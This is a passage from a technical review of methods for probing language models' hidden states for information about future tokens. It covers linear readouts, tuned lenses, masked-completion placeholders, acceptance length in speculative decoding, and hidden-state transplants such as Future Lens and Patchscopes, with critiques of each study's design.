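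The choice of training loss can also change what the second form predicts. If the loss is the squared distance between ĥ and the true later state, the best estimate is the average of the states that could follow. For "She moved to", this is the average of the states after "New", "San" and "Los", weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Averaging states averages the scores that enter the softmax, which is not the same as averaging the probabilities it outputs.

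Suppose the vocabulary held only the five second words, and each had a probability of about 0.001 after a first word it does not belong with. The averaged state would then give "Jersey" about 18 per cent and "Angeles" about 7, although their marginal probabilities are 5 and 20 per cent. Kim and Lee avoid this problem by computing their KL loss after the output step, where the best possible prediction is the marginal distribution.

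### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The second form extends two older tools for reading the ordinary next-token prediction out of intermediate layers. The logit lens applies the model's output step directly to an intermediate state. This is the same as setting A to the identity matrix and c to zero, so it needs no training. Belrose and colleagues found it unreliable. It produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, and it gave implausible ones for BLOOM, another open model. For their tuned lens, they trained a matrix and a vector for each layer to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the last layer's. Its predictions had substantially lower perplexity than those of the logit lens.

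| Readout | Matrix A | State it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity, untrained | h(t, L) |
| Tuned lens | learned, d × d | h(t, L) |
| Future-state readout | learned, d × d | h(t + k − 1, L) |

At k = 1, the future-state readout is the tuned lens. Its target is h(6, 28), and later layers add to h(6, l) without replacing it, so the identity matrix is a sensible first guess for A. The change from k = 1 to k = 2 is larger than the table suggests, because the new target, h(7, 28), starts from the embedding of "New". The readout has to estimate h(7, 28) from the state at "in", which the model computes before it processes "New".

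Training a readout matrix can make the readout less interpretable. *LatentLens* (2026) reports tuned lenses for vision-language models, fitted on about 1.15 million image-token positions. Compared with the untrained logit lens, they improved interpretability by 1.8 percentage points in one model and reduced it in three. In one of the models, it fell by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. Training started from the identity matrix, which is equivalent to the logit lens, so in these cases it moved away from a more interpretable readout. The lenses were trained to match the last layer's output, not to be interpretable, so they may still have reached a low loss. Someone who saw only the trained readout would wrongly attribute its poor interpretability to the hidden states.

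### A thousand passages from the Pile

*Where's the Plan?* applied the direct form to ordinary text, using 1,000 sequences from the Pile for training and 200 for validation. Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B each continued the sequences with greedy decoding. For every layer and several offsets k, a probe was trained to predict the token k places ahead. All probes were trained for ten epochs with the same settings.

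Accuracy fell steadily as k increased and matched a word-frequency baseline at k = 8. This held in every layer of all three models, for both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. The paper concludes that representations of future tokens are not a generic property of hidden states, and uses the result as a negative control for its probes on rhyming couplets.

The training set is small for that kind of conclusion. The 200 validation sequences supplied about 21,000 positions, or 105 each, so the 1,000 training sequences probably supplied about 105,000. The probes have between 778 million and 1.4 billion weights, or roughly 7,000 to 13,000 per training example. A token that occurs once in every 100,000 tokens would be a target about once. A probe can therefore fit chance patterns in the training text, and its accuracy on new text may fall to the baseline or below it, even if a better matrix exists.

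The confidence intervals don't cover this risk. They are narrow, about half a percentage point either way, but they reflect only how precisely the validation set measures these particular probes, not how much the probes would have differed with another 1,000 sequences. They also treat the 21,000 positions as independent. If right answers within a sequence had a correlation of only 0.05, the intervals should be about two and a half times as wide.

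Top-5 accuracy can also miss information at this distance. The baseline's five guesses are always the most frequent tokens, such as the comma and "the". Suppose a state encodes that the passage is about football, and a probe uses this to raise the probability of "goal" from 0.05 per cent to 1 per cent. Cross-entropy would register the gain, but the top five guesses would stay the same. An overlap in top-5 accuracy is therefore compatible with linearly readable information about the topic at k = 8, but not with much information about which word comes next in an ordinary sentence.

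The couplet probes found a clear signal with only about 1,000 training examples, one per poem, although rhyme leaves fewer words to choose from. If states in ordinary text encoded the eighth token as plainly, the larger Pile training set would probably have been enough to show it. The lack of a separate test set doesn't weaken this argument, because choosing settings on the validation data would have raised the scores. On balance, the experiment makes a strong, easily readable signal at k = 8 unlikely in these models, but it cannot rule out a weak one.

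Two quick checks would show how much the small training set lowers the probe's accuracy. One is to train on 250, 500 and 1,000 sequences and plot the accuracy at k = 8. If it is still rising at 1,000, the probe needs more data. The other is to train a probe on the last layer at k = 1. With greedily generated text, the model's own unembedding, which is itself a linear readout, predicts the next token from the last-layer state without error. Any shortfall from 100 per cent in the trained probe is therefore due to the fitting, not the state.

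### Comparing models on the same positions

*LightMTP*, from October 2026, avoids much of this difficulty by comparing ordinary next-token models with models that had an added training objective about later tokens. All the models had about 1.4 billion weights, and all the probes had the direct form. For each offset from 1 to 20, the researchers sampled up to 2 million positions from held-out text, trained the probes on 80 per cent of them and tested on the rest. They used the same positions for every model.

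The positions are identical, so every model has the same targets. The difficulty of the text at k = 10 lowers all the scores, so it can't explain a difference between two models. The training sets are also much larger relative to the probes. Each state has 1,536 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, so each probe has about 50 million weights, or about 31 per training example.

The data appears to be split by position rather than by document, so passages from one article could end up in both the training and test sets. This may inflate the absolute scores, particularly at long range, where a probe can do little more than recognise the article. It affects comparisons between models less, since they all share the same split.

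Probe scores depend closely on the form in which a model holds information. The model with the best scores from k = 2 to k = 5 follows a design by Gloeckle and colleagues, in which extra output matrices predict the tokens at k = 2, 3 and 4 directly from the last hidden state. These matrices are direct-form readouts, so training rewarded the model for exactly what the probe measures. A sister model has a full transformer layer before each extra output, so it can keep information about later tokens in a form that a layer can use but a single matrix cannot. Its lower scores at these offsets therefore do not show that it holds less information.

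The extra-matrix design scored below the ordinary next-token model from k = 12 onward, even though it had seen about 21 per cent more text in training, so a lack of data does not explain the gap. The difference at k = 12 is also relevant to the Pile experiment, because the two probes should have scored equally if both had been reduced to word frequencies. Some linearly readable information probably remains at that distance, though part of it may come from the split by position.

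*LightMTP* weighs the loss at k = 1 against the gain at later offsets with an "anticipation cost":

anticipation cost = increase in next-token error / gain in probe accuracy beyond k = 1

Error is measured in bits per byte of text, relative to the ordinary model. Four versions of the paper's own method, which trains the model to predict its own later hidden states instead of later tokens, had the lowest ratios of error to gain. The extra-matrix design came fifth, and two other methods had ratios about a hundred times the lowest. The ratio can mislead on its own, because it can be low for a method that changes almost nothing and becomes very large when the gain is close to zero.

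Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found a similar pattern in much simpler text. They trained models with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. They then fitted 20 linear probes to each frozen model, one per offset, and scored them by cross-entropy. Models trained to predict several tokens were clearly worse than an ordinary model at k = 1, and for two of the three multi-token methods the probe scores declined sharply with distance.

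Teoh and colleagues' method trains the model so that a small network can compute the next hidden state from the current one and the next token. A model trained this way matched the ordinary model at k = 1 and scored best at long range, up to 20 tokens ahead. The best method in each study was the researchers' own, but the two studies agree on the result that matters for probing: training on a few specific future tokens improves the readout mainly near those tokens.

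### Larger probes and coarser targets

A linear readout fails if the state contains the information but no weighted sum of the state's numbers recovers it. On layer-14 states from GPT-J, for instance, the linear readouts were right about half as often at k = 2 as a transplant with a learned prompt, though the transplant also received the token in between. An obvious remedy is a more flexible probe, such as a small neural network with one or more layers between the state and the prediction.

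Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used two-layer networks as probes on a language model with more than 300 million weights that had learned an artificial grammar with 32 tokens. Each probe received the hidden states from all layers and all positions of the prompt. One set of probes predicted a later token, with a separate probe for each offset, and another set predicted the last-layer state at a later position. The token probes were clearly better than chance only for the immediate next token, while the state probes had similar errors at every offset. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

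They also argue that a linear probe is a special case of such a network, and that the network's score is therefore an upper limit on what a linear probe could extract. This is true of the best network in the family, but not of the one that training finds. With 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per state and prompts of up to 24 tokens, the network's input has up to 590,000 numbers. A linear readout from one state to 32 tokens has about 33,000 weights, and could easily do better than the trained network with the same training data.

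The paper's measure of dependence suggests that the probes missed something. On the same grammar, the dependence between compressed codes for the prompt and for later states declined over about ten tokens instead of vanishing after the first. The two measures have different targets, so the comparison is loose. But a larger probe doesn't settle whether information is absent. It is also more likely to learn the task itself, which control tasks are meant to detect.

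A probe's task is also easier if it predicts a property of the answer instead of a specific token. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) predicted six properties of a whole answer from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. These included the answer's length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story and the option chosen in a multiple-choice question. The probes had one hidden layer, and the researchers searched for the best width and language-model layer, using separate data for training, validation and testing. The probes beat random guessing on all the classification tasks, and their predictions of length and steps correlated with the true values. Accuracy stopped improving at 128 hidden units or fewer. The hidden layer seems unnecessary for predicting length, since *How Much is Left?* (2026) predicts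 the number of tokens still to come from frozen states with a single linear layer. A choice among four animals needs only four rows of weights, which makes these probes far easier to train than a readout over the whole vocabulary, but they reveal little about the wording. For example, a state may encode that the answer will be long because the question is hard, without encoding any of the words in it.

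## Set up masked completion

Masked completion appends placeholders to the text and has the language model predict later tokens at those positions. This uses the model's existing ability to turn hidden states into words, which a linear readout has to learn from scratch.

With two placeholders after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the run has eight positions:

| Position | Input | Attends to positions | Output predicts | Offset k |
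|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | "in" | 1–6 | "New" | 1 |
| 7 | placeholder 1 | 1–7 | "York" | 2 |
| 8 | placeholder 2 | 1–8 | "City" | 3 |

At every position the model outputs a distribution for the token that comes next. Placeholder i stands at position t + i, so its output is a prediction for position t + i + 1, which is offset i + 1:

q(i + 1) = softmax(U · norm(h(t + i, L)))

The offset differs in some trained versions. In *FlexDraft* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), placeholder i predicts the token at its own position, so its offset is i.

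The placeholders don't change the hidden states of the six words or the prediction of "New". In ordinary generation, position 7 holds the embedding of "New" and attends to the same six words. Masked completion runs the same computation with a vector that carries no information about "New", so the target is the marginal distribution over the word after it, not the distribution conditioned on "New". The placeholder can still get information about "New" by attending to the late-layer states at "in", which encode it, but this leaves few layers for getting from "New" to "York".

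### Acceptance length

Most researchers who use masked completion want to generate text faster, so they report acceptance length instead of accuracy at each offset. The program feeds the guessed tokens back into the model, compares them with what the model would have produced by itself, and keeps them up to the first mistake. Acceptance length, written τ, is the number of tokens generated divided by the number of runs. A run always yields at least one token, so τ = 1 means that the first guess was never right, whatever the later ones were. With one guess per placeholder,

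τ = 1 + P(first guess right) + P(first two right) + P(first three right) + …

Suppose two probes each make two guesses in four runs, and every placeholder is right half the time.

| Run | Probe A: guesses right | Tokens | Probe B: guesses right | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | 3 | first only | 2 |
| 2 | both | 3 | first only | 2 |
| 3 | neither | 1 | second only | 1 |
| 4 | neither | 1 | second only | 1 |
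| τ | | 2.0 | | 1.5 |

The probes are equally accurate at k = 2 and at k = 3, but probe B's right answers in runs 3 and 4 don't count. The order of the accuracies also matters. If the guesses are independent, accuracies of 90 per cent at k = 2 and 30 per cent at k = 3 give τ = 2.17, while the reverse gives 1.57. A probe can therefore have a low acceptance length because it predicts poorly at k = 2, even if it predicts well at k = 3. The average also leaves out some positions, because the program skips ahead after a right guess and never starts a run from the tokens it skipped. Scoring each placeholder separately on a fixed set of positions would show how accuracy changes with offset.

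### Untrained placeholders

Goel and colleagues train nothing at all. Their method, Embedding-Space Probing (ESP), sets every placeholder to the mean of the prompt's token embeddings and moves it a tenth of the way towards the embedding of each new token:

m = (1/t) · Σ e(j), then m ← m + 0.1 · (e(new) − m)

The choice of placeholder vector matters little. With a single placeholder in Llama 3.1 8B, τ was 1.62 for the prompt mean, 1.60 for vectors drawn at random from the embedding distribution and 1.56 for copies of recent prompt tokens. In a 3B model, even vectors far outside the normal range of embeddings lowered τ only from 1.65 to 1.61. The predictions evidently depend much more on the context than on the placeholder vector.

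ESP takes a list of guesses from each placeholder. In the example, the first run produces "New" and a list of, say, 14 candidates for the token after it. The second run processes "New", the 14 candidates, and one placeholder after each of these 15 tokens. An attention rule hides the candidates from one another. If "York" is on the list, the output at "York" supplies "City", so the run yields two tokens. The run processes 30 tokens in parallel, a number Goel and colleagues call the block complexity.

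With one placeholder, τ − 1 is the share of runs in which the true token at k = 2 was among the candidates. For the 8B model, this share was about 42 per cent with four candidates, 62 per cent with 14 and 73 per cent with 29. For the 3B model, it was about 41, 56 to 59, and 65 per cent. These are top-m scores, and a fixed list of the 29 most common tokens would also include the true token fairly often.

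Goel and colleagues compare ESP, at the same block complexity, with other training-free ways of guessing future tokens. Prompt lookup finds an earlier occurrence of the latest words and copies what followed. STAND extends this with stored probabilities. Lookahead decoding collects short word sequences that the model generates in parallel.

| Model | Block complexity | Prompt lookup | STAND | Lookahead | ESP |
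|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 1.44 | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 1.44 | 1.64 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 1.69 | 1.70 |

Prompt lookup always uses a block of about 10, so its figures don't change. ESP has the highest average in every row, although its lead over lookahead decoding on Qwen3-32B nearly disappears at 60. Prompt lookup uses no activations but reaches 1.44 on the Llama model, so copying from the visible text can account for a good part of an acceptance length. STAND beat ESP on the Llama model in coding, summarisation and retrieval tasks, where answers repeat the prompt.

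These experiments provide little evidence about offsets beyond k = 2. Adding a second placeholder, and doubling the block to accommodate it, raised τ in the 8B model from 1.63 to 1.71. Adding a third and doubling the block again raised it to 1.76. The tree of candidates makes this test harder than it looks, because ESP attaches guesses for k = 3 only to the top guess for k = 2. If "York" is the second guess for k = 2, a correct "City" at the second placeholder doesn't count.

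### Similar states, similar predictions

To see why a blank slot can produce the right token, Goel and colleagues compared the hidden state at the placeholder with the state at the real token that later replaced it. In the example, both states are at position 7, one computed from a blank and the other from "New". They measured the cosine similarity between the states on 100 creative-writing prompts in the 3B model. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For guesses that the program later accepted, similarity rose after about layer 15 and reached an average of about 0.45. It levelled off near 0.35 for rejected guesses.

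They also prove a lemma that links similarity to the list of candidates. A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding row with the final state, so exchanging two states with cosine similarity s can change it by at most

c · √(1 − s), where c = √2 · (length of the longest row) · (length of the state)

In the worst case "York" loses this amount and a rival gains it, so the lead of "York" shrinks by at most twice as much. Let Δ be its lead over the token in m-th place at the real state. "York" is then certain to be among the placeholder's top m candidates if

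s > 1 − (Δ / 2c)²

The proof assumes that the two states have equal norm. This loses no generality, because multiplying a state by a positive number does not change the ranking of its scores.

The threshold is high compared with the accepted tokens' average similarity of 0.45. The largest possible lead is √2 · c, when the row for "York" points along the state and the rival's row points the opposite way. Even that lead gives a threshold of 0.5, so the lemma can never guarantee anything below that similarity. With a tenth of that lead, the threshold would be 0.995. The lemma is correct, but it assumes that the whole difference between the two states reduces the lead of "York", and in practice most of the difference probably has little to do with the ranking.

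The remaining evidence is the measured gap between 0.45 and 0.35. It is consistent with later layers moving the placeholder's state towards that of a real token. But the gap could also arise because some passages are easy to predict, which would raise both similarity and acceptance. Goel and colleagues leave open how the relevant information enters the placeholder's state.

### Trained placeholders

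The smallest step beyond ESP is to train only the placeholder vectors. In *PaSS*, Monea, Joulin and Grave (2023) did this with a 7B Llama model, training four placeholders of 4,096 numbers each, or 16,384 numbers in total. Generating 512 tokens of code took 12.5 seconds in the ordinary way, 9.8 seconds with the trained vectors, and 12.3 seconds with untrained placeholders all set to the embedding of the "unknown word" token. The tiny gain from untrained placeholders is consistent with ESP, because Monea and colleagues drew a single guess from each placeholder, whereas ESP checks a list, and a token that is usually among the top 14 may seldom be the one drawn.

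Samragh and colleagues, at Apple, found that training of this kind moved the correct tokens from the top 200 to the top 10 in their arithmetic example. For their main experiments, they used Tulu3-8B, a Llama-type model, with eight placeholders and two trained additions.

The first is an adapter on the model's weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's existing matrix W. In the gated version a switch I(t) controls the addition:

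y = W · x + I(t) · A · B · x

The gate I(t) is 1 at placeholders and 0 at ordinary tokens. With 4,096 numbers per state and a rank of 128, A and B together have about a million weights, compared with nearly 17 million in a square W. The gate matters because the model must still check the guesses. Accuracy on a science question benchmark dropped sharply during training with ordinary LoRA but held steady with the gate, because ordinary tokens pass through only the original weights and cannot attend to placeholders.

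The second addition is a sampler head, a small two-layer network that chooses each token with the previous one in view:

scores = U · MLP([embedding of previous token; placeholder state])

Giving the head the previous token makes mismatched pairs like "San York" less likely, but it also changes the target. The head has already received "New" when it predicts "York", so its score should be grouped with those for conditional targets. Samragh and colleagues found that adding the head improved acceptance more than raising the rank of the adapters did.

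They also trained the placeholder's final state to be close to the state at the real token by penalising the squared distance between them. This directly encourages the similarity that Goel and colleagues measured in an untrained model, and it lengthened the accepted stretches somewhat further.

Acceptance length, averaged over 13 benchmarks, was 1.67 with one placeholder and 3.17 with eight. With eight placeholders, it varied by task, from 1.91 on trivia questions to 5.22 on school mathematics and 5.35 on coding. Samragh and colleagues call these results speedups, but the figures count tokens per run, not seconds. The gain in speed can be smaller. ESP produced 1.71 tokens per run on Llama 3.1 8B, but generation was only 1.38 times as fast.

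On school mathematics, going from seven placeholders to eight raised acceptance length by 0.27, so all eight guesses were right in roughly 27 per cent of runs. The first seven were right in about 35 per cent, so when they were, the eighth was also right about three times in four. This rate is not the general accuracy at k = 9, because runs that got this far were in highly predictable passages, such as the repetition of an equation, and the sampler head had a correct token to build on at each step.

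### Is a model with adapters still frozen?

A model with gated adapters is not frozen under the strict definition given earlier, which excludes small trainable add-on modules. Monea and colleagues' placeholders satisfy that definition because they are only inputs. But the definition is meant to prevent training from putting "York" into the states under study, and gated adapters can't do that because they act only at the placeholders. The hidden states of the six words, and the keys and values in the cache, still come from the original weights.

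It makes sense to treat the adapted path as a trained probe that contains a copy of the language model. Its success is evidence about the cached states, though some of that success may come from what the probe learned in training. It isn't evidence that the original model would make the same predictions at a blank slot, which only untrained placeholders can test.

The worry about learning is serious for a probe this large. If the adapters cover every linear layer of an 8B Llama model, rank 128 gives about 335 million trained weights. Samragh and colleagues therefore reduced the rank in steps down to 1, which leaves about 2.6 million, and still found a reasonable acceptance length without the sampler head. They conclude that the pretrained model already has substantial knowledge of future tokens and that the adapters mostly organise it. The result supports this view, though 2.6 million weights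 could also store many common phrases.

### Cached context and extra computation

If placeholder 1 outputs "York", the state at "in" may already have contained "York". Or the placeholder may have attended to "Madison Square Garden" and computed the location in its own 28 layers, as the model would normally do at "New". Masked completion measures what the model can compute about the future from its whole cached context, using extra parallel computation, so it doesn't show that any one stored vector contains the answer.

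ESP's results by task at least partly fit the second possibility. With one placeholder and a block of 30, τ in the 8B model was 1.73 on retrieval tasks, where the prompt includes documents, and 1.56 on role-play. Copying from a document requires access to positions far back in the prompt.

Suleymanzade and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate the effect of the cache from that of the computation at the placeholders. They used looped models, which pass each token through the same block of layers several times, and trained adapters that are active only at the placeholders. The placeholders go through the block once and attend to the keys and values from either the first pass over the context or the last. In a looped version of Llama 3.2, the last-pass cache raised acceptance length from 5.2 to 5.9 on school mathematics and from 4.1 to 5.4 on a set of reasoning tasks. The placeholders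 did the same amount of computation in both conditions, so the gain came from what the later passes had added to the cache. But the placeholders also did well with the first-pass cache, so a large share of the prediction did not depend on the later passes.

The same experiment shows why a low score is weak evidence that information is missing. In Ouro 1.4B, another looped model, Suleymanzade and colleagues first tested a single untrained pass on the ordinary next token. Its predictions matched the full model's 88 per cent of the time when it used the first-pass cache, but only 33 per cent when it used the last-pass cache. After training, the last-pass cache gave the better results on all five benchmarks, so it had contained the information in a form that the untrained first pass could not use.

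In ordinary models, the depth of the computation and the depth of the cache usually increase together. When Suleymanzade and colleagues gave placeholders only the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, generation became 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast; with the first four layers, it became 2.5 to 3.0 times as fast. Zhang and colleagues instead added placeholders only in the last few layers, where they trained the attention matrices and kept the feed-forward parts frozen. Generation with Qwen3-8B became 4.59 times as fast on average. A few late layers can evidently do much of the computation needed to predict future tokens if the context has already passed through the earlier layers, although this result also relied on trained matrices about 6 per cent of the size of the model.

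### Restrict attention to one state

A change to the attention rule would bring masked completion closer to a probe of a single state. Let the placeholder at position i attend only to itself and to the last context position t:

A(i, j) = 1 if j = i or j = t, otherwise 0

In the example, the placeholder could then receive information about the landmark only through "in". If it still produced "York", some state at "in" must have carried the information it needed. But the placeholder attends to "in" in every layer, so it draws on all the states from h(6, 0) to h(6, 27). To test a single vector, the researcher would also block attention to "in" in every layer except one. If only layer 15 were left open, for instance, the placeholder would depend on h(6, 14) alone, which comes from the layer Pal and colleagues used for their transplants.

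The placeholder receives only the key and value computed from the state. In Llama 3.1 8B these have 2,048 numbers together, half as many as the state, so some of the state's content may not reach the placeholder. Hiding the first token of the text could also disrupt the computation for reasons unrelated to "York", because models tend to direct a lot of attention to that token even when it is irrelevant. If the text opens with a fixed start marker, the researcher can leave that marker visible. No earlier token feeds into it, so its states are the same for every prompt and cannot reveal the answer. The researcher can also check the setup by imposing the same restriction on the real token "New". If the model can no longer predict "York" even then, a failure at the placeholder would be weak evidence about what the state contains.

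When there are several placeholders, placeholder 2 normally attends to placeholder 1, so a score at k = 3 could partly reflect computation at the first placeholder. The attention rule above also removes this link. In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried (2026) tested the effect of such links in diffusion models, which learn to fill in blanked-out positions of a text in any order. Without attention between the blanks, accuracy fell from 80 to 68 per cent on sudoku and from 97 to 72 per cent on logic puzzles. In a related left-to-right model, extra blank positions helped only if training gave them tokens of their own to predict. He and colleagues trained their models for this purpose, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a frozen model.

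### Learned inputs without a context

Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, tested how much text a frozen model can output in one run when its inputs are free to vary. They replaced the context with one learned vector, e, followed by many copies of a second, m. For each target text, they adjusted the vectors for up to 5,000 steps until the model's output at each position matched the text. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced up to 724 tokens of natural text in a single run with at least 99 per cent accuracy.

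One vector was not enough even for two tokens because a token's position in a Llama model affects how attention is divided, but not the values being averaged. If all inputs are identical, every position averages the same values and produces the same output. With e in front, each position can give e a different share of its attention and so produce a different output. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov, 2026) found that attention to e was typically strongest at early positions and declined at later ones.

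The same procedure also worked for 512 tokens of randomly chosen words, which no model could anticipate, so the answer must have been in the learned vectors. The long outputs therefore don't show that the model had planned the text in advance. The vectors are large enough to hold it, since 512 tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000 take at most 8,700 bits, or roughly one bit for each of the 8,192 numbers in e and m. For this reason, Bondarenko and colleagues call the task reconstruction rather than generation.

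However, the vectors held more than a list of tokens. Outputs could be longer for natural text than for random words, and vectors for different continuations of the same passage were closer together than the continuations' similarity would explain. So what the model has learned about language contributes to the decoding, though the experiment can't show how much.

In masked completion, placeholder vectors fitted to one particular continuation can contain that continuation regardless of the context. Monea and colleagues avoided this by fitting one set of vectors on many texts and testing it on others, so anything specific to a test passage had to come from its context.

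## Transplant a hidden state into another prompt

In masked completion, a placeholder can normally attend to "Madison Square Garden", but a transplant removes the original text and keeps only one hidden state from it. The researcher runs the model on "Madison Square Garden is located in" and saves h(6, l), the state at "in" after layer l. The researcher then runs the model on a prompt unrelated to New York, such as "Please, tell me something about". After layer l, the researcher replaces the state at the last token, "about", with h(6, l), and the remaining layers continue from there. If the model then writes "New York City", all the information specific to Madison Square Garden must have come through that one vector.

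### Which layers see the transplanted state

Suppose the researcher makes the transplant after layer 14 of GPT-J's 28 layers and then feeds in "New" as the next token.

| Position in the second run | Layers 1–14 | Layers 15–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens before "about" | run as usual | run as usual |
| "about" | runs as usual | continues from h(6, 14) |
| "New", added next | attends to the original states of "about" | attends to states built on h(6, 14) |

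Attention first uses the transplanted vector in layer 15. The keys and values of "about" for layers 1 to 14 were computed from the generic prompt and stay in the cache. In general, later tokens can attend to a state transplanted at layer l only in layers above l.

A transplant after the last layer therefore doesn't affect the computation at later tokens. At k = 1 it reproduces the original prediction exactly, because only the output step remains. At k = 2 it has no effect, so the model predicts "York" from only the other prompt and "New".

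Pal and colleagues got their best results from the last layer at k = 1 but from the middle layers for later tokens. They concluded that the middle layers encode information about subsequent tokens, but the method would produce part of this contrast in any model. An early transplant leaves many layers to process the state, but the state has had few layers in which to take in information from "Madison Square Garden". The reverse is true of a late transplant. The two effects balance at the layer 14 peak, but this may not be the layer where the model holds the most information about "York". The last-layer score is still useful because it shows how well the prompt and the supplied tokens perform without help from the state.

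### Generic prompts and learned prompts

Pal and colleagues first tried four hand-written prompts, each ending where a name or phrase would come next. Two were "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" and "The multi-tokens present here are", each followed by an opening quotation mark. The third introduced a list of the concepts in "this hidden state" and ended with an opening bracket. The fourth began with an end-of-text marker, introduced a description of a concept, and ended with a colon. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the original text and transplanted it into the same layer at the last token of the prompt.

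Every later token can attend to the words of such a prompt in every layer, and those words make some continuations likely regardless of what the state contains. Pal and colleagues therefore treat a failure as a sign that the information may be less prominent in the state rather than missing from it.

Their second version replaces the words with a soft prompt of ten learned vectors. Each layer has its own soft prompt, with 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 trained numbers. The transplant overwrites the state at the tenth vector. For k = 2, training looks for the vectors c that bring two distributions together:

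p = model's output after [original text, "New"]

q = model's output after [c₁ … c₁₀, "New"], with h(6, l) in place of the tenth vector's state after layer l

c = the vectors that minimise the average KL divergence between p and q

Training passes the error signal back through the frozen model and changes only the soft prompt's vectors. Pal and colleagues found that soft prompts trained for an offset of k = 2 worked best and also did well at other offsets, while those trained for other offsets did poorly at k = 2.

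Both distributions have "New" in their input, so the target is conditional on it. At k = 3, the run receives "New York" and has to predict "City". Like any trained probe, the soft prompt can learn common phrases, so "New" might produce "York" whichever state the researcher transplants. A text whose true continuation is "New Jersey" is a much stronger test of the state than one that continues with "New York".

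### Read the output: "Marty McFly from"

Pal and colleagues turned the learned prompts into a display, which they call the Future Lens. GPT-J splits "Marty McFly from" into the five tokens "Mart", "y", "Mc", "Fly" and "from". The display has a column for each token and a row for each of the 28 layers. Every cell shows the four tokens that come out when the state from that position and layer goes into the soft prompt for that layer, and darker cells mark higher confidence. These are some of the cells for "from":

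| Layer | Four tokens read from the state at "from" |
|---|---|
| 7 | Australia movie. [line break] |
| 13 | Boston movie "Back |
| 17 | movie Back to the |
| 24 | 1989 to the Future |
| 25 | Back to the Future |
| 28 | Back future. [line break] |

From layer 5 to layer 13, the first token always names a place, as expected after "from". The word "movie" first appears at layer 7 and "Back" at layer 13, and the film's whole title appears with high confidence at layer 25. The state at "from" evidently gains information about the film as it passes through the layers.

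In six of the seven layers from 17 to 23, the last three tokens are "Back to the", but the first is "movie" or a year. Scoring by position would count these cells as wrong, because the correct token at k = 2 is "to", but a person reading the grid can still see that the state identifies the film. The first token may be less reliable than the rest because the soft prompts were trained for k = 2.

In the bottom row, "Back" is the model's ordinary next-token prediction. The transplanted state cannot reach later positions from layer 28, so "future" comes from the soft prompt and the tokens before it. Three of the cell's four tokens therefore don't show what the state encodes.

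Tokens within a cell don't always fit together. At "y", layers 12 and 13 give "Greenberg" followed by "Donough", which makes sense only after "Mc". Either the state makes the later tokens of "McDonough" more likely even when the first token is wrong, or the program supplied "Mc" itself, as in training. Transplanting the state at "from" in an unrelated phrase, such as "a letter from", would be a useful check on the whole grid. If "movie" still appeared, it would be coming from the soft prompt.

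### The general scheme

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe a family of methods that includes the Future Lens. The researcher chooses a source state h(i, l), a target prompt, a position i* and layer l* in the run on that prompt, and a mapping f, and then makes the replacement

h*(i*, l*) ← f(h(i, l))

The second run may also use a different model. With other choices, the same formula gives the lenses that read the next token from intermediate layers.

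| Method | Target layer | Mapping f | Target prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | last | none | makes no difference |
| Tuned lens | last | learned matrix and vector | makes no difference |
| Future Lens | same as source | none | generic phrase or ten learned vectors |
| Token identity | same as source | none | random tokens, each repeated after an arrow |
| Feature extraction | any | none | a phrase such as "The largest city in x" |

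The token-identity prompt contains a few tokens, each with its copy, and ends with the slot for the transplant, so the natural continuation is a copy. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used it to recover the ordinary next token in four models with 6 to 13 billion weights, including GPT-J. From layer 10 upwards, the prompt beat both lenses in every model, with a gain of up to 98 per cent in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers all the methods did poorly, though the tuned lens did slightly better.

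The comparison somewhat favours the transplant because it runs the state through all the remaining layers, which both lenses skip. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also fitted their tuned lens by squared distance between states, instead of training it to match the output distribution as Belrose and colleagues did. The result shows that an intermediate state can lead the model to its next token without the original context, but it covers only k = 1.

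To test feature extraction, Patchscopes transplanted the hidden state of a name such as "United States" into the prompt "The largest city in x" and checked whether "New York City" appeared in the next 20 tokens. In GPT-J, the transplant did significantly better than a trained linear probe on 6 of 12 kinds of fact and worse on one. However, an answer counted if it appeared for any target layer, so the transplant had 28 attempts while the probe had one. The Future Lens transplants didn't have this advantage, because each source layer was paired with a single target layer.

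### What remains of the placeholder

The slot "x" in such a prompt has its own states in the layers below the transplant. These states do not affect the first output token, but every later token can attend to them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination, and it matters only for offsets beyond k = 1.

Their clearest case is "Paris Hilton". They took the hidden state of the name and transplanted it in place of an "x" in a prompt that lists people, countries and companies with short descriptions. With states from the first six layers, Vicuna 13B described a kind of pasta, then the hotel chain, then the socialite as the layer increased. From layer 7 onwards, it described "x" as a placeholder or a variable. The information about Paris Hilton was presumably still present at layer 7. But each state was inserted at the same layer it came from, so a later transplant left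 more layers in which the following tokens could attend to the original "x".

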